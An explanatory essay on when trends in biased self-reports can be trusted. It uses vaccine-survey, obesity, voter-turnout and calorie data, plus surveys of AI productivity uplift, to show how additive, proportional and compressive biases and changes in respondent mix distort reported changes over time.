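# When trends in biased self-reports can be trusted

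## Biased reports and the trends drawn from them

A self-report is an answer that people give about themselves, such as how many hours they worked, how satisfied they are with a product, or how much faster a new tool makes them. Governments, companies and researchers collect many self-reports, mostly because nobody else has the information or because getting it another way would cost too much. The answers contain errors, and often most of the errors are in the same direction, which statisticians call *bias*. Biased answers are misleading about any one date, but under certain conditions they still correctly show change over time.

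A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy will show 82 when someone weighs 80 kilos in January, and 77 when they weigh 75 in June. Both readings are wrong, but the difference between them, five kilos, is right because subtraction removes the shared error. The value at one date is the *level*, and the change between dates is the *trend*. The scale's owner can rely on the trend without even knowing that the levels are wrong, as long as the error is the same on both dates. If a spring loosens in the meantime and the scale reads four kilos heavy by June, it will show 79, and the five-kilo loss will look like three.

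### Bias, noise and the size of the sample

A scale can also be unreliable without being biased, if it shows a slightly different number each time the same person steps on it. This kind of error is called *noise*. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so four times as many readings halve it. Bias stays the same however many readings are averaged, so a thousand people who weigh themselves on the heavy scale will get a precise average that is still two kilos too high.

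*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's official count of first vaccine doses. The largest survey, which the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University ran through Facebook, collected about 250,000 answers a week. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, but by May 2021 the survey's estimate was 17 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, which the polling firm Ipsos had recruited much more carefully, was 4 points too high at the same time and had been closer before that. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April the Facebook survey was about as informative as a random sample of fewer than ten people. Part of the error arose because the Facebook survey underrepresented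 people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points, and those people were less likely to have been vaccinated.

Subtracting one reading from another removes a steady bias but increases random error. If different people answer each time, the difference between the two averages is about 40% noisier than either average alone, because each average has its own random error. The noise is negligible with 250,000 answers a week, but in a survey of twenty colleagues it can easily be larger than the change the survey was meant to detect.

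### How self-reports go wrong

Self-reports can be biased because the people who answer don't represent the group being studied, or because their answers are inaccurate. Survey researchers have names for the common kinds of inaccuracy.

*Social desirability bias* is respondents' tendency to give the answer they think they ought to give. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, trace it to fear of concrete consequences, worry about what others will think, and the wish to think well of oneself. They gathered studies that could check each person's answer against a record, and the errors can be large. In a study of businesses in Uganda, 85% of those that had evaded tax denied it.

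Faulty recall produces bias wherever a question asks for a quantity that people never counted. Time spent on social media is a typical case. Researchers knew that people's answers about it contained error but knew little about what form the error took, so Ernala, Burke and colleagues examined ten survey questions with 49,934 respondents in 15 countries in *How Well Do People Report Time Spent on Facebook?*

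Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever the question proposes, a habit known as *acquiescence*, which may have affected the vaccine surveys. The Facebook survey asked people directly whether they had had a vaccination. The Ipsos panel asked whether they knew anyone who had, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of several possible answers, so respondents could say yes without claiming to have been vaccinated themselves. *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), a reply from two of the people who ran the Facebook survey, raises this as one of many possible explanations, but nobody had tested it by putting both wordings to the same population.

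### Judging an imagined alternative

Questions such as "how much slower would you be without AI?" raise a different difficulty. A programmer who finished a job in three hours with an AI tool has some idea of how long it took, but has no memory or record to show how long it would have taken without the tool, because that never happened. Social scientists call such an unrealized alternative a *counterfactual*.

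Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, tested how well people answer such questions. They took three American employment programs that researchers had already evaluated with randomized experiments, and used the experimental data to estimate how much each program had helped different kinds of participants. They then checked whether the participants who said a program had helped them were the ones it had helped. They found essentially no relationship in two of the programs and a modest one in the third, which they tentatively attributed to a better-worded question.

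The answers still followed a pattern. In an earlier paper on one of the programs, *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, the same economists found that participants' judgments tracked things they could see: how much service they had received, how well they were doing now, and how much they had improved. People seem to answer an easier question instead of the one on the form. A programmer who did this by comparing their work now with their work a year ago would credit AI with gains that came from ordinary learning on the job.

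People can estimate counterfactuals reasonably well in some settings. In *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, McKenzie surveyed entrants in a business plan competition whose winners received an average of $50,000. He asked them how likely they would be to be running a firm if their result had gone the other way, and what staff and monthly sales they would have. Those who had not won expected that winning would have had a large effect, and their expectations were reasonably accurate. The concrete questions and large prize probably helped.

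With AI tools, it is often unclear which alternative the respondent should imagine. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from an AI safety group about a staff survey at the AI company Anthropic, separates several meanings of *uplift*, which is how many times more a person achieves with AI than without it. The respondent might imagine redoing last week's tasks without AI, or think about how many extra colleagues the company would need if nobody had AI, or how much faster everyone would have to work to make up for its loss. These interpretations can give very different numbers.

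METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, gives an example in its early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers. A researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand, and does the rest of the week's work at the old speed. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks. That sounds like a 3.9x uplift, but the website may be worth very little, and the researcher would never have built it by hand. METR's respondents gave a median of 3x when asked about speed and, depending on the wording, medians between 1.4x and 2x when asked about the value of their work.

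People can misjudge even the half of the comparison that they observe. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), Yu, Cheng and colleagues asked 401 people to predict how long 24 short tasks would take, such as naming ten Olympic medalists or summarizing an article, and had 836 others do the tasks, either alone or with a chatbot. The predictions were about right for working alone but too low by almost a minute for working with the chatbot. Overall the chatbot saved no time, but those who used it rated the work as less effortful, and Yu and colleagues suggest that people may mistake ease for speed. The tasks were small and the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, so we can infer little from the size of the error about programmers in late 2026. They could well confuse effort with time too, though. In *Measuring the Impact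 of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a METR trial, experienced programmers erred in the same direction, expecting AI to speed them up but taking 19% longer with it.

### Why people fall back on trends

The obvious remedy for biased self-reports is to measure directly. For AI tools, this means running a randomized trial that assigns some tasks to be done with AI and some without, and times them all. Such trials are slow and expensive, and they are getting harder to run. METR (2026) found that developers now avoid working without AI, which distorts the sample, and it has considered shorter, more intense experiments and higher pay to address this. The trials also take more effort as the tools improve, because each task done without them then requires more extra work. Evaluators outside AI have long faced similar problems. Smith and colleagues quote a colleague's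 remark that thousands of social programs will never be able to afford a good evaluation, while many of them can and do survey their participants.

A survey, on the other hand, is cheap to run and even cheaper to repeat. In 2020 the Facebook survey went from an idea to worldwide use within weeks, and it soon collected more than a million answers a week. METR asked its technical workers, in the same words for each year, to estimate the value uplift for March 2025 and March 2026 and to forecast it for March 2027. The medians were 1.3x, 2x and 2.5x. The increase from 1.3x to 2x is a *recalled trend*, because respondents gave both figures at the same time and had to remember the earlier one. METR would like to repeat the survey with the same people, which would remove the reliance on memory.

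The reasoning about the scale might also apply to numbers like these. Perhaps everyone exaggerates, and neither 1.3x nor 2x is right. But if people exaggerated just as much about 2025 as about 2026, the growth is real.

The designers of the Facebook survey knowingly took this risk. In spring 2020 nobody knew how many infected people had no symptoms, and many people with a cough had an allergy, so a survey of symptoms could not measure how many Americans had COVID-19. Reinhart and Tibshirani explain that it was never intended to. A sudden jump in reported symptoms in one county would be worth knowing about even if the level of reported symptoms meant little.

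### The constant-bias assumption

In *Partnering with Facebook on a university-based rapid turn-around global survey*, Kreuter, Barkay and colleagues (2020) told analysts to concentrate on changes over time, because the errors were "likely to remain constant over relatively short periods of time". The *constant-bias assumption* is that the error in a set of reports is the same at every date compared, so it cancels out. The error need not be small. In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) checked the Indian version of the Facebook survey against government records for 2021. The survey's estimate of the share of adults with a first vaccine dose was typically 39 percentage points too high, but its estimate of the weekly change in that share was typically off by 0.3 points.

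Anyone who wants to rely on the assumption has to know what exactly must be constant, and then whether it is.

Asking the same question of the same sort of people with the same habits is not enough to make a trend trustworthy. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine an interviewer so intimidating that everybody claims to have had the vaccine. If the true share rises from 50% to 80% while that interviewer stays on the job, the survey will show 100% both times and miss the increase. The error shrinks from 50 points to 20 even though the interviewer is just as intimidating.

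They also work through a case that errs the other way. Half the population is keen on vaccines and half is wary, and the keen half are twice as likely to have had a dose and four times as likely to answer the survey. The survey will show 18% vaccinated when the true figure is 15%, and 72% when it is 60%. The overstatement grows from 3 points to 12, although no one's chance of answering has changed. For the trend to be accurate, the size of the error has to stay constant, and a constant cause does not guarantee that.

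In the vaccine case, the official count could show whether the error stayed constant. Bradley and colleagues report that the Facebook survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January 2021 to 17 in mid-May, so the survey got the changes wrong as well as the levels. Reinhart and Tibshirani reply that a survey can track trends as long as its biases stay constant or change slowly, and that the Facebook survey's biases did change slowly.

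Both positions have some merit, and the difference between them is largely how far apart the two dates are. In the American data that Yang and colleagues analyzed, the typical error in a week's change was 0.7 points, compared with roughly 13 for the level. But a week's change is itself only a few points, and small errors in the same direction add up. Between early February and mid-May, the true share of adults with a first dose rose from 16% to 62%, a rise of 46 points, while the survey's figure rose 56 points, from 21% to 77%. An official could have used the survey to tell whether the campaign was moving quickly, but would have picked too early a date if they had used it to work out when the campaign would reach the remaining adults.

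## Which trends survive a constant bias

How much of a trend survives depends on how the reports relate to the truth. Statisticians often describe the relation with a straight line:

report = *a* + *b* × truth + noise

The number *a* is the part of the report that doesn't depend on the truth, and *b* is how much the report changes when the truth changes by one unit. A perfectly accurate respondent has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. Fallesen, Loft and colleagues (2026) use this equation in *Long-Term Recall Error in Retrospective Family Surveys* to study how well Danes remember when they lived with a partner. They call systematic errors in *a* and *b* *location bias* and *scale bias*, respectively. The bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy has *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The intimidating vaccine interviewer produces *a* = 100% and *b* = 0, since the reports no longer depend on the truth.

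Averaging over many people removes most of the noise. If *a* and *b* are the same at both dates, subtracting the earlier average from the later one gives:

change in reports = *b* × change in truth

The *a* cancels out, however large it is, but the *b* remains. The error in the average report is *a* + (*b* − 1) × truth. If *a* and *b* are steady, this error stays constant as the truth changes only when *b* is exactly 1.

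### Additive bias, proportional bias and compression

Suppose that AI did not make a group of programmers any more productive in one year, so their true uplift was 1.0x, but a year later it let them achieve 50% more, an uplift of 1.5x. These figures and the biases that follow are invented.

If true uplift rises from 1.0x to 1.5x and everyone overstates it by 0.4, the survey will show a rise from 1.4x to 1.9x. This is *additive bias*, with *b* = 1. The reported increase of 0.5 is exactly right, but the reported growth rate is too low, at 36% instead of 50%.

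If everyone instead multiplies their uplift by 1.4, the survey will show 1.4x and then 2.1x. With this *proportional bias* (*a* = 0), the growth rate of 50% is right, but the difference of 0.7 is too large.

People who are unsure may also stick close to a moderate answer, so their reports move less than the truth does. This is *compression*, where the slope *b* lies between 0 and 1. If reports follow 0.9 + 0.5 × truth, a true rise from 1x to 1.5x will appear in the survey as a rise from 1.4x to 1.65x, which is in the right direction but half as large.

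| | First year | Second year | Difference | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.0x | 1.5x | 0.5 | 50% |
| Additive bias (+0.4) | 1.4x | 1.9x | 0.5 | 36% |
| Proportional bias (× 1.4) | 1.4x | 2.1x | 0.7 | 50% |
| Compression (0.9 + 0.5 × truth) | 1.4x | 1.65x | 0.25 | 18% |

All three biases produce a reported uplift of 1.4x in the first year. A company that had measured the true uplift that year would know that its staff overstated it by 0.4, but not which kind of bias they had. If staff reported 1.9x in the next survey, the true uplift could be 1.5x (subtracting 0.4), about 1.36x (dividing by 1.4) or 2.0x (undoing the compression). Checking the reports against the truth once is not enough to correct later ones.

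Uplift adds a complication because "no effect" is 1x, not zero. A programmer who exaggerates the *gain* from AI by 40% will correctly report 1.0x when there is no gain, but will report 1.7x when the truth is 1.5x. In the equation, this bias is *a* = −0.4 and *b* = 1.4, and it distorts both the difference and the growth rate. "People exaggerate by 40%" can mean either this bias or the proportional bias in the table.

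With three dates, a survey with a steady *a* and *b* can also show whether progress is speeding up. Suppose the true uplift goes on to reach 2.5x in the third year, so that the second rise is twice as large as the first. The compressed reports will go from 1.4x to 1.65x to 2.15x. They understate both rises, but their second rise is also twice as large as their first.

All of this fails if *b* changes. *Exposure measurement error correction in longitudinal studies with discrete outcomes* (2025) simulates health studies that correct an imperfect measure with a *validation sample*, a group with both the imperfect measure and a direct one. The results were substantially biased when the correction ignored a change over time in how the measure related to the truth. Changes as strong as the simulated one may be rare in epidemiology.

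### When the direction is safe

The straight line is only a model, but one relation holds for any kind of error. Since the average report is the truth plus the bias:

change in reports = change in truth + change in bias

If the programmers whose true uplift rises from 1.0x to 1.5x overstate it by 0.6 in the first year and not at all in the second, their reports will fall from 1.6x to 1.5x. The survey will show a decline when true uplift rose by half, even though its second-year figure is accurate. If the overstatement shrinks only to 0.2, the reports will rise from 1.6x to 1.7x, a fifth of the true increase.

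The reported trend therefore has the right direction unless the bias shifts the opposite way by at least as much as the truth changes. Compression never shifts the bias that much. In the table, the compressed reports are 0.4 too high in the first year and 0.15 too high in the second, so the bias falls by 0.25 while the truth rises by 0.5. With the intimidating interviewer, the bias falls by exactly as much as the truth rises, so the reports show no change.

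A bias that moves in the same direction as the truth cannot reverse the trend, but it can greatly exaggerate it. If the overstatement grows from 0.2 to 0.6, the programmers' reports will rise from 1.2x to 2.1x. If the truth does not change, even a small *bias drift*, or change in the average error, will look like a trend.

A reported rise reflects a real rise if the bias grew by less than the reports did. If reports go from 1.4x to 1.9x, there was a real rise as long as people's overstatement grew by less than 0.5. Among the technical workers METR surveyed, reports rose from 1.3x for 2025 to 2x for 2026. Their overstatement would have to be 0.7 greater for 2026 than for 2025 to explain the whole rise. Knowing the most the bias could have changed also gives a range for the true rise. If the bias changed by at most 0.2 in either direction, a reported rise of 0.5 means a true rise of between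 0.3 and 0.7.

### Points or percentages

"People exaggerate as much as they used to" could mean that they add the same number of points to the true value or that they add the same percentage. These can't both hold once the true value has changed. For example, an overstatement of 0.4 is 40% of 1.0 but 27% of 1.5.

If reports exceed the truth by the same amount *c* at two dates and are also the same multiple *k* of the truth at both, then *c* equals (*k* − 1) × truth at each date. That is possible only if *k* is 1, meaning there is no bias, or if the truth is the same at both dates, meaning there is no trend.

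The American vaccine figures show how much the choice between measuring bias in points and as a ratio can matter. Between early February and mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey's error tripled from 5 to 15 points, but the ratio of its estimate to the true share barely changed, from 1.31 to 1.24. The survey therefore showed the vaccinated share growing 3.7-fold, close to the true 3.9-fold. Reinhart and Tibshirani's example of keen and wary people also produces a proportional error, with the survey always showing 1.2 times the true rate. Such an error can't continue indefinitely, because a survey that showed 1.24 times the truth would pass 100% when the true share reached 81%.

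Whether the bias adds or multiplies matters less when the true value has changed only a little. If the programmers' true uplift had risen from 1.0x to 1.05x, adding 0.4 would give 1.45x and multiplying by 1.4 would give 1.47x, and few surveys are precise enough to distinguish the two. This is another reason to trust short-run comparisons more than long-run ones.

Measuring change in points or in percentages doesn't affect the direction of a single average, because going from 1.4 to 1.9 is an increase either way. The choice can affect which of two groups changed more. If engineers go from 1.0x to 1.5x and designers from 2.0x to 2.7x, the designers gained more in points (0.7 versus 0.5), but the engineers gained more in percentages (50% versus 35%).

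### The same problem in economics

Economists face this difficulty when they compare groups to measure a policy's effect. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of American states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. These states already differed from the others, so comparing the two groups afterwards would be misleading. Economists instead take the change in the share of people with insurance in the expanding states and subtract the change in the other states. This method, *difference-in-differences*, relies on the assumption of *parallel trends*, which is that without the policy, the average in both groups would have changed by the same amount.

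Roth and colleagues point out that the assumption allows the groups to differ for reasons unrelated to the policy, as long as the resulting bias is the same at both dates. This is the same constant-bias assumption, but here the bias is a gap between two groups of states rather than between reports and the truth.

Economists also have to choose whether to compare changes in percentage points or in percentages. Suppose, with invented figures, that coverage rises from 80% to 88% in states that didn't expand Medicaid and from 60% to 70% in states that did. If coverage would otherwise have risen by the same 8 points everywhere, the expanding states would have reached 68%, and the policy added 2 points. If it would have risen by the same 10% everywhere, they would have reached 66%, and the policy added 4 points, twice the first estimate.

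*When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows when the choice of scale makes no difference. Economists usually study proportional changes by taking logarithms, which turn equal ratios into equal differences. Trends that are parallel in the original units will generally not be parallel in logarithms. They are parallel on every scale essentially only if the two groups are as similar as if people had been assigned to them by lottery, if nothing would have changed in either group without the policy, or if the population is a mix of people who fit the first description and people who fit the second.

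Applied to surveys, this means the scale makes no difference if the reports are accurate, if the truth did not change, or if the only people who misreport are people for whom nothing changed. The last case is consistent with the algebra for *c* and *k*, though it may not seem so, as an example from Roth and Sant'Anna shows. Half of their hypothetical workers are young, and their earnings rise over time in the same way in both groups. The other half are older, and their earnings differ between the groups but do not change. Average earnings rise by 10.47 in both groups, from 22.65 in one and from 51.10 in the other. The average of the workers' log earnings also rises equally, by 0.50. This is possible even though average earnings grow by 46% in one group and 20% in the other, because the average of many logarithms is not the logarithm of the average.

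"The same in proportion" can also mean more than one thing. *Identification of Child Penalties* (2026), which studies how having children affects men's and women's earnings, treats the logarithmic and multiplicative versions of parallel trends as separate assumptions. It argues that the way people with different earning prospects sort into different groups probably violates every version.

Data can sometimes rule out the possibility that trends are parallel whatever scale is used. Roth and Sant'Anna looked at American states that raised their minimum wage and used the changes in other states to estimate how many people would have earned each wage without the increase. Starting from 2007, the calculation gave a negative number of people earning between about $5 and $7 an hour in 2015. Since that is impossible, trends could not have been parallel on at least one scale. Starting from 2010, the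 calculation gave no clear evidence of a problem, though this does not prove that the choice of scale was harmless. They advise using knowledge of the subject to argue for a particular scale.

For self-reports, that knowledge would be about how people arrive at their answers. An employee who forgets to count a weekly two-hour meeting underreports by two hours however long the week is, which is an additive error. One who guesses total hours from an unusually busy day makes an error closer to proportional. It's harder to say how programmers estimate uplift. The question asks for a multiple, so proportional errors seem more natural to me than additive ones, but a respondent who favors a particular round number would produce compression.

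*Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) shows that, once researchers have excluded several other problems, groups have parallel trends exactly when the traits that distinguish them have the same relationship with the outcome, measured in points, before and after the treatment. In a survey, respondents' optimism would have to add the same number of points to their answers at both dates, which constant optimism does not guarantee.

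### When different people answer

The average bias can also change when no individual's bias does, because the mix of respondents can change. Suppose a survey reaches cautious programmers, who overstate their uplift by 0.1, and enthusiasts, who overstate it by 0.7. If enthusiasts are 20% of respondents in the first year, the average bias is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22. If they are 60% in the second year, it is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.46.

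This is *composition change*. If two groups each have a steady bias, the drift equals the change in one group's share multiplied by the difference between their biases, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. There is therefore no drift if the groups have the same bias or if their shares stay constant.

If everyone's true uplift rises from 1.0x to 1.5x, this survey will show a rise from 1.22x to 1.96x, which is 0.74 instead of the true 0.5. If the enthusiasts' share falls from 60% to 20% instead, the survey will show a rise from 1.46x to 1.72x, only about half of the true one. In both cases, the reported rise within each group is 0.5. An analyst who knew who belonged to which group could therefore recover the trend by measuring the change within each group, or by giving the groups the same weight in both years. But surveys record people's job and age more often than their enthusiasm, so the analyst may not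 be able to identify the groups that matter. Asking the same people each time solves the problem as long as they keep answering.

The groups can be kinds of work as well as kinds of people. A programmer might overstate the uplift by 0.7 on new code and by 0.1 on maintenance. If new code takes up a growing share of the week, the programmer's average bias will grow even though the bias on each kind of work stays the same.

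In their Danish study, Fallesen and colleagues compared people's reports of living with a partner with the national population register. The two disagreed for 8% of people even about the present, which requires no memory. To isolate the effect of memory, they subtracted this 8% from the disagreement about each earlier year. If the two sources disagreed for 14% of people about ten years ago, for example, memory would account for 6 points. They argued that the 8% could be treated as constant because the register had worked in the same way throughout.

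However, the respondents were up to twenty years younger in the years they were recalling. The register can mistake a man and a woman who share a flat for a couple, and young people may well share flats more often. The register could therefore have been wrong about more of the respondents in the past without any change in its rules. To check this, Fallesen and colleagues recalculated the baseline using each respondent's age in the year in question, and their main result held up.

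### Evidence that errors shrink towards the average

Compression occurs in practice. Bound and Krueger (1989), in *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data*, compared the 1976 and 1977 earnings that Americans reported to the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey, with the earnings their employers reported to the Social Security Administration. They had both figures for both years for 2,924 men and 465 women, all heads of households. The Social Security records were capped at the maximum taxable amount, which nearly half of the men reached, so Bound and Krueger used a statistical model to account for earnings above it.

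Among people below the maximum, the average error was close to zero, and more than 40% of answers were within 2.5% of the recorded figure. But men tended to understate high earnings and overstate low ones. Bound and Krueger's estimates imply a *b* of about 0.8, so a man who earned 10% more than another would on average report about 8% more. For changes from one year to the next, the implied *b* is lower, about 0.65. Women's answers about a single year showed almost no shrinkage.

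The errors also persisted from one year to the next, with a correlation of 0.40 for men and 0.10 for women. Subtracting one year's reported earnings from the next year's therefore removed only part of the error. For men, the variance of the error in the change was about two-fifths smaller than if the errors in the two years had been unrelated. Bound and Krueger concluded that the reported changes still contained "more news than noise", which was better than many economists had feared.

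One objection is that the payroll records could be wrong. If a record is too high by accident, the person's answer will look too low in comparison, and this will happen most often among people with high recorded earnings. Errors in the records could therefore look like shrinkage. Bound and Krueger replied that the same thing should then have happened with the women, whose records were presumably no more accurate than the men's. Hyslop and Townsend (2018), however, found shrinkage in another set of matched earnings data when they assumed that the official records were free of error, but the finding did not hold up when they dropped that assumption.

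Even if the shrinkage is real, the reported trend in average earnings may still be accurate. Suppose everyone's answer lies a fifth of the way from their true earnings to that year's average. High earners' understatements and low earners' overstatements will cancel out, and the average will be right every year. The trend in the average shrinks only if people's answers are pulled towards something that changes less than their true earnings, such as what they earn in a typical year.

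Something like this may happen over the business cycle. Surveys that follow the same workers over time show inflation-adjusted wages rising in booms and falling in recessions. Kim and Solon (2005) reexamined this evidence in *Implications of Mean-Reverting Measurement Error for Longitudinal Studies of Wages and Employment*. After allowing for errors that pull reported wages towards the average, they concluded that the true swings may be even larger.

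## Surveys in which the bias was measured at several dates

If a survey and an independent measurement of the same thing have both run for years, researchers can subtract one from the other at each date and see whether the difference changes. Few such pairs exist, and the longest-running ones cover body weight, voting, food, working hours and churchgoing.

### Body weight

Weight is the clearest case because scale readings are not seriously disputed. Health surveys ask people their height and weight and use the answers to calculate *body mass index* (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters. A BMI of 30 or more counts as obese. People tend to overstate their height and understate their weight, so surveys that rely on their answers underestimate how common obesity is.

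*The Bias in Self-Reported Obesity from 1976 to 2005*, by Connor Gorber and Tremblay, compared how the gap between measured and self-reported obesity changed in Canada and the United States. According to the summary in *Temporal trends in misclassification patterns of measured and self-report based body mass* (Shiely, Perry and colleagues, 2010), the gap stayed about the same in the United States but doubled in Canada in about a decade, from 4 percentage points to 8. The self-reported trend in Canada was therefore 4 points too low.

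The bias looks steadier in more recent Canadian data. Shields, Connor Gorber and colleagues, in *Bias in self-reported estimates of obesity in Canadian health surveys*, found that men understated their weight by an average of 1.9 kg in 2005 and 2.2 kg in 2008, and women by 2.8 kg and 2.7 kg. A correction formula based on the 2005 errors also worked well in 2008; for example, it raised the reported obesity rate among men from 18.5% to 24.9%, close to the measured 26.1%.

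Many of the American figures come from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which interviews people at home and later weighs and measures them in a mobile clinic. *Comparisons of Self-Reported and Measured Height and Weight, BMI, and Obesity Prevalence* (Flegal, Ogden and colleagues) covers its nine rounds from 1999 to 2016. Reported obesity was on average 3.1 percentage points too low for men and 4.2 points too low for women, with no significant change over time. *Temporal trends in obesity prevalence, weight loss attempts, and weight loss* (Feng, Si and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to 2023. In every round from 2011 onward, the average BMI based on people's answers was 0.7 to 0.9 below the measured average. The measured average rose by about 1.0 in that time while the gap varied by only about 0.2, so the error in the reported rise can't have been much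 more than a fifth of the measured rise.

The obesity gap stayed steady even though some of the errors behind it changed. Flegal and colleagues found that both men and women exaggerated their height more over time, and that obese men increasingly understated their weight. This changed the error in men's average BMI but not the error in the share of men who were obese, presumably because few of the men whose answers got worse were close to the obesity threshold. So the same answers can give an accurate trend in one statistic and a distorted trend in another.

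NHANES participants also know that a physical examination will follow, which gives them a reason to be honest. Two other national surveys, which have no examination, found lower rates of self-reported obesity than NHANES did, by 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points among men and 4.9 and 5.7 points among women. Shields and colleagues found a similar difference in Canada. In a survey that told people in advance that they would be measured, men understated their weight by only 0.6 kg and women by 1.6 kg, and the error in the obesity rate was about half as large as in the surveys that gave no warning. A survey that started or stopped warning people could therefore show a trend in self-reported obesity even if actual obesity stayed the same.

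This may have happened in Ireland, where reported obesity was lower in 2007 than in 1998 but measured obesity was higher. Shiely and colleagues compared three national surveys. Reported obesity was 16.8% in 1998, 18.1% in 2002 and 14.4% in 2007, while measured obesity was 21.2%, 26.0% and 24.4%. The gap grew from 4.4 points to 7.9 and then 10.0.

But the first two surveys weighed only 208 and 331 people, and the 1998 gap amounts to just nine people. Participants in 1998 and 2002 also knew when they answered that a nurse would examine them, whereas those in 2007 found out only afterwards. Shiely and colleagues doubt that this explains the trend, because the gap had already widened between 1998 and 2002, before the procedure changed. Still, if warning participants halves the error, as it seems to have done in Canada, the 2007 gap would have been about 5 points under the old procedure, hardly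 more than in 1998.

The bias shrank in Australia. Hayes, Clarke and Lung (2011), in *Change in bias in self-reported body mass index in Australia*, compared more than 9,000 adults in 1995 with a similar number in 2007–2008. Men understated their average BMI by 1.2 in the first survey and 0.6 in the second, and women by 1.4 and 0.7. As a result, reported BMI rose more than measured BMI, by 1.40 compared with 0.83 for men and by 1.34 compared with 0.68 for women. The procedure differed somewhat here too, because the measurements took place two or three weeks after the interview in 1995 but were part of it in 2007–2008, so some people may have expected to be measured.

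Hayes and colleagues had reason to expect the bias to grow, because heavier people understate their BMI more and Australians had become heavier. They suggest that it shrank because media coverage and public health campaigns made people more aware of their own weight. Shiely and colleagues also consider publicity, but as a possible reason why Irish answers became less accurate, since obese people may not want the label. They prefer the explanation that people's sense of a normal weight had shifted. These explanations are plausible, but nobody could have used them to predict which way the bias would move.

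### Voting

American surveys have long found that more people say they voted than actually did. *Validation*, a study that checked survey answers against records, reports that 78% of respondents to the National Election Study (NES), a long-running academic survey, said they had voted in the 2008 presidential election, compared with an estimated 57% who had. People misreported only where one answer was more socially desirable. Their answers about race and party, for instance, were accurate.

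Burden (2000), in *Voter Turnout and the National Election Studies*, found that the gap between turnout reported in the NES and official turnout in presidential elections more than doubled, from 11 points in 1952 to 24 points in 1996. Official turnout fell steadily after 1960, but reported turnout did not. On these figures, the bias rose as turnout fell, so anyone who used the survey to study trends in voting would have missed the decline.

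McDonald (2003), in *On the Overreport Bias of the National Election Study Turnout Rate*, replied that the two rates described different populations. The survey aimed to represent people who were eligible to vote, while the official rate divided the number of votes by the number of people old enough to vote, including noncitizens and others who weren't eligible.

When official turnout is calculated as a share of all adults, a rise in the share who are ineligible to vote can make a constant bias look like a growing one. Suppose 60% of eligible people vote in every election and 75% say they did. If 2% of adults are ineligible, official turnout will be 58.8%, and the gap will be about 16 points. If the ineligible share later grows to 8%, official turnout will fall to 55.2% and the gap will grow to about 20 points, even though eligible people vote and exaggerate as much as before.

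McDonald matched the two populations and found that the gap did not grow systematically from 1948 to 2000. If he is right, the survey's trend was roughly correct, and the official rate overstated the decline in voting. But Burden found that the gap grew only marginally in elections to the House of Representatives, which is harder to fit into this account because a faulty population count should have affected those figures as well.

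The turnout gap has at least two possible sources. Voters may be more willing than nonvoters to answer surveys, or nonvoters may claim to have voted. Enamorado and Imai separated these by matching respondents to two surveys about the 2016 election with a national file of more than 180 million voter records. According to the records, turnout among the respondents was close to the true rate, so most of the gap came from false claims. Educated people and those interested in politics were more likely to claim falsely that they had voted, so a change in who responds could change the average bias here too.

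A survey with a small national error can also have large local ones. Democracy Fund (2025) compared 2024 turnout in the Current Population Survey with actual vote counts. The survey's overstatement was fairly small nationally but large in many states, and turnout in Washington, DC was almost 25% lower than the survey estimate. Because many Black Americans live in Washington, errors like this distort comparisons between racial groups.

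### Calories

NHANES also asks people what they ate in the previous 24 hours, and its staff convert the answers into calories. Archer, Hand and Blair (2013), in *Validity of U.S. Nutritional Surveillance*, tested the results from nine surveys between 1971 and 2010. They had no direct measurement of what people ate, so they estimated how much energy each person burned in a day, since people whose weight is stable must eat about as much as they burn. They used a formula based on age, sex, height and weight, which the Institute of Medicine had fitted to laboratory measurements.

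Reported intake was below this estimate in every survey, by an average of 281 kilocalories a day for men and 365 for women. In a second test, Archer and colleagues compared reported intake with the energy the body uses at rest. They treated anything under 1.35 times the resting amount as implausible, since hardly anyone could live on so little for long. By this standard, 59% of men and 67% of women gave implausible answers, and a different formula for resting energy gave a similar result.

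The gap shrank abruptly between the second survey (1976–1980) and the third (1988–1994), from 323 to 183 kilocalories for men and from 506 to 325 for women. Archer and colleagues attribute this to better methods. The third survey covered more weekend days, had better-trained staff, and used computer-assisted interviews that took people through the previous day several times. Respondents remembered more of what they had eaten, so reported intake rose. Archer and colleagues call this rise "merely an artifact", though other researchers took it for a real increase in eating and a cause of the obesity epidemic.

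The paper's numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The gap shrank because reported intake rose by 140 to 180 kilocalories more than estimated needs did. But estimated needs rise with body weight, by roughly 15 kilocalories a day for each kilogram in men, and Americans were getting heavier. The part of the rise in reported intake that matches this increase in needs could well be real.

The American food supply is a third source of evidence. According to *Food availability of glucose and fat, but not fructose, increased*, the energy available per person, after allowing for losses, rose by 173 kilocalories a day in the 1980s and by 271 in the 1990s. That is more than the shrinking gap can explain. Archer and colleagues object that figures for food losses are poor, and that some of the extra food may have gone to waste. It seems most likely that Americans did eat more and that the improved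 interviews exaggerated the increase.

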